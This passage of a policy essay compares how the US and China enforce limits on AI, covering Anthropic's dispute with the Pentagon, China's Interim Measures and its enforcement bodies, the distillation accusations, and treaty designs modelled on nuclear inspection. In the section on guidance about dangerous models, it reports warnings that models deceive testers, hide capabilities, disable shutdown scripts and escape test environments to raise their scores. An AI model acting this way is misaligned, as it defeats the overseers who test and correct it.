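How the government can override a limit on its use of AI depends on who set the limit. It can respond to a company's terms by buying from another supplier, punishing the company or trying to compel it. The defence secretary can rewrite a Pentagon directive. A president can often leave a treaty openly, as the United States has done several times, but cannot withdraw from a statute. A president who cannot get Congress to repeal a statute may be tempted to rely on a secret legal opinion that it does not apply.

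Courts are most useful against measures the government takes openly. Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done because Trump and Hegseth had announced it online, and the company won a preliminary order in San Francisco less than three weeks after suing. People under secret surveillance usually cannot prove that they have been harmed, and Americans whose data the Pentagon searched with another company's AI would face the same problem.

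Judges also hesitate to intervene during a war. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of managing military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the military from using a rival's model for the two purposes Anthropic had refused.

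Officials can stop a programme from within if they know about it and are willing to lose their jobs. The threatened resignations in 2004 changed Stellar Wind faster than any lawsuit did. However, if AI can sort through a nation's records, a surveillance programme could need fewer analysts, leaving fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

A company's refusal to help matters little if competitors will do the work. After 2001 the phone company Qwest reportedly declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, while larger companies supplied theirs. The designation of Anthropic makes refusing riskier. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. AP (2026) reported that Microsoft and retired military leaders also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

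Congress could do the most to limit the government's use of AI, because a statute binds the government whichever supplier it uses. A defence bill in July included language that would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). That would make it safer for companies to refuse terms, but it would not restrict how the military uses AI from other suppliers. Congress would have to write limits like Anthropic's into law to restrict that use.

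To enforce limits on the government's use of AI, Congress would need to know whether agencies were obeying them. Officials told only a few members of Congress about the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping, including Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. In July 2003 he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme remained secret for more than two years.

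## How China treats its own AI safety rules

China produces few records like the lawsuits, leaks and senator's letter that revealed how Washington dealt with limits on surveillance and AI. No Chinese developer has fought the army in open court, and there is little reliable reporting on how the army uses AI. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on official texts and on cases where the government visibly restrained its companies or let them go ahead.

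### What the binding rules cover

China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar products are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

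A company that does offer a service to the public must train its models on lawful data and explain its training data and algorithms if inspectors ask. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service, and other laws allow heavier penalties.

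This leaves out much of what worries AI safety researchers. A developer could train a very capable model, keep it inside the company and use it to build a stronger one without coming under the Interim Measures. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another gap. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that merely releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, and that the developer loses much of its control once people have copies.

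The Interim Measures do not mention the armed forces, but they cover only public services, so they do not apply to a model that the army uses internally. China's data security law also leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi that commands the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act has much the same effect through an explicit military exemption. China differs in publishing almost nothing about the rules its army follows instead.

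### Guidance on dangerous models

Chinese officials do write about the risks that the binding rules leave out. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that models may break rules to finish a task, deceive the people testing them or hide what they can do. It describes reports that some models disabled a shutdown script and that others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get better scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may be unable to foresee or control how fast it improves.

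A developer that ignored all this would break no law. A foreign ministry spokesperson described the framework as a set of recommendations, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. It asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch the training. (American law does not either, though Amodei has proposed it.)

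The binding assessments have concentrated on dangers other than a model escaping human control, which was not among the 31 risks listed in the same committee's 2024 technical requirements for those assessments. The list included eight kinds of banned content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and nine kinds of discrimination.

China may be moving toward mandatory safety rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard requires developers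 to hold back an agent that fails a test, it will be a much better guide to Beijing's priorities than the framework is.

The framework gives equal weight to development and security, but calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off chips and software. Beijing therefore counts dependence on American suppliers as an AI safety problem, while Washington restricts those supplies for its own security.

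### Who enforces the rules

Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures, and the most important is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It answers to a Communist Party commission on which Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, holds a position. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

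A regulator in this position has a lot of power over companies but very little over the leadership. If the leadership wanted a system that failed a safety test, officials could warn their superiors, ask for conditions or work slowly, but they could not appeal to an independent legislature or court. Chinese companies can sue agencies over some decisions, but the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing challenges to acts of state in fields such as national defence. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work, so a developer that tried to impose Anthropic's two limits on the Chinese security services would have little legal protection.

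China also lacks an agency with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to stop them. Several institutes can run tests, but they do not set national security policy. The foreign ministry negotiates on AI but cannot give orders to the economic planners, the police or the army. An AI agreement signed by a Chinese diplomat would therefore do little to constrain the army unless Xi and the Central Military Commission backed it.

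The Asia Society finds a similar gap in the United States. The government's main centre for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. Political leaders can override the technical experts in both countries, though American companies and members of Congress have more ways to object afterwards than their Chinese counterparts.

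Since 2018, the Chinese military has used small groups under the Central Military Commission to look for breakthroughs at companies in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an and to connect those companies with military users. This shows that the military wants commercial AI, but it doesn't show which models the military has adopted or how it tests them.

### When growth came first, and when companies paid

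The clearest case of Beijing loosening an AI rule came in 2023. The CAC published a strict draft of the Interim Measures in April, then issued a looser final version in July with six other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the industry ministry.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No stated exemption | Exempt unless offered to the public |
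| Accuracy of training data | The provider must guarantee it | The provider must take effective measures to improve it |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | For services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Retraining after a model produces banned content | Within three months | No deadline |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | None |

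The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out the exemption for research and internal use. The final text also added a promise of "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Growth was probably a large part of the reason for the changes, since the agencies that joined are responsible for industry and investment. Parts of the draft were also nearly impossible to obey, because no developer could guarantee that all its training data was true.

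In the same episode, the state made its industry wait. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules. Several major products came out only after the rules took effect in August 2023. The companies lost time while American rivals were quickly gaining users.

The government has imposed much larger costs when it saw a threat to its control of data. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later, after Didi had left the New York Stock Exchange, the CAC fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws.

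Beijing's caution over American chips in 2026 fits the same pattern. Washington had approved the sale of up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips to each of about ten Chinese companies. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The American terms required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. The article also attributes the delay to American licensing conditions, so Beijing's caution was only part of the cause, but it left Chinese developers short of computing power.

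These cases show that Beijing will make some sacrifices for a rule, but in each of them the government was protecting something it already considered vital, such as control over public opinion, data or supply chains. None shows it giving up an AI capability that the army or the security services wanted. When a rule hurt only economic growth, the results were mixed. The government delayed the chatbots, then weakened the rule, and since early 2026 it has pushed to put AI into every industry.

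### The fear of containment

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse of AI and keep it "always under human control". He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Ng and Chan treated this request as a criticism of American limits on sharing technology (Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

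Chinese officials fear that safety talks are a way to contain China, and the fear has some basis. The Korea Times traces it to American blacklists and export controls. Amodei pairs his proposal to pace frontier development with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because the United States was ahead, and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a slowdown on these terms would keep China in second place.

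But we cannot infer from this whether China would accept a fairer slowdown. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a deal as containment if it capped both countries equally and gave China easier access to chips. Washington has not offered such a deal, so Beijing has not had to show whether it objects to the terms or to any limit at all. Beijing would rather write the rules through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it would have more influence.

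Xi also did not offer to narrow China's own use of national security as a justification. Since 2014 he has promoted a "comprehensive" idea of security that covers the economy, culture and technology as well as defence, and the CAC invoked national security against Didi. In the July speech, Xi condemned broad security claims when other countries use them to restrict trade, but he gave no reason to expect that Beijing would exclude its own army from a security exemption in an AI treaty.

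### The charge that Chinese companies copied American models

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the six companies have sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT since late 2024. They allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' ban on customers in China, and switched to another route when one was blocked. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

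China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charge had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry mostly defended distillation and did not address the alleged use of resellers in detail.

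The American account names specific companies and models, but some of its dates do not fit. According to the account, DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The basic charge could still be true, since Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar ones, but both compete with the companies they accuse.

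Even if every detail is right, the charge is weak evidence about compliance with safety rules. The companies would have broken private American firms' terms of use, not a treaty or a Chinese safety law, and the agencies themselves call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique". If the Chinese government knew what the companies were doing and let them continue, but did not direct them, it would have failed to protect foreign businesses, which is less serious than breaking its own promise.

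The charge matters more for how an AI agreement would work. If it is accurate, leading Chinese companies will go to great lengths to get around a foreign rival's restrictions, and Beijing will not necessarily stop them. An American limit on who may use a model would then restrain China less than it appears to. Negotiators would also need Beijing to accept explicit responsibility for what its companies do, because otherwise Beijing could blame the companies for any breach.

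### Independent regulators and the nuclear example

Some treaty plans depend on regulators with considerable independence from politicians, which China does not have. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a 20-year halt to the most powerful AI, enforced by national regulators of this kind. They could shut down training runs, revoke licences and break up companies.

Critics of this design argue that it would fail in China even if the government signed in good faith. The regulator would answer to party leaders who also want AI to succeed, and it might begin by making small concessions, such as accepting an understated report of a training run. Local officials, who gain from growth and prestige, might also protect a successful local developer. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched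 off monitors to protect their factories. This changed when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local governments.

The critics would rely on technical competence, strong central backing and outside checks instead of independence. Their model is China's civil nuclear industry. Its regulators sit inside ministries under party leadership, but they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By most accounts, the industry has a good safety record. The government has also been willing to delay the industry's expansion for safety. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it stopped approving new nuclear plants until October 2012 and inspected the existing ones.

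The nuclear example shows that China can follow a technical safety regime without an independent regulator. It is much weaker evidence that China would follow safety rules that conflict with its security interests. A reactor accident would hurt China whatever its rivals did, so China has a strong reason to prevent one, and its pause in building nuclear power stations did not give the United States a military advantage.

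The inspections also do not cover military sites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to admit inspectors. China admits them voluntarily at civilian sites that it lists itself, and the IAEA inspects only some of those. The United States has a similar agreement that excludes sites of direct importance to its national security. China also used to voluntarily tell the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium it held, which can be used in bombs, but it stopped for years after 2017. Its nuclear arsenal grew quickly in the same period, though that does not prove a connection.

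An AI agreement on the nuclear model could work for commercial developers, with Chinese officials running the tests and foreign inspectors checking selected data centres. Beijing might accept this more readily than a regulator outside party control. But to limit the most powerful AI in either country, the inspections would also have to cover computing that the armed forces use. Both governments accepted nuclear inspectors only after making sure they could keep the inspectors away from the weapons.
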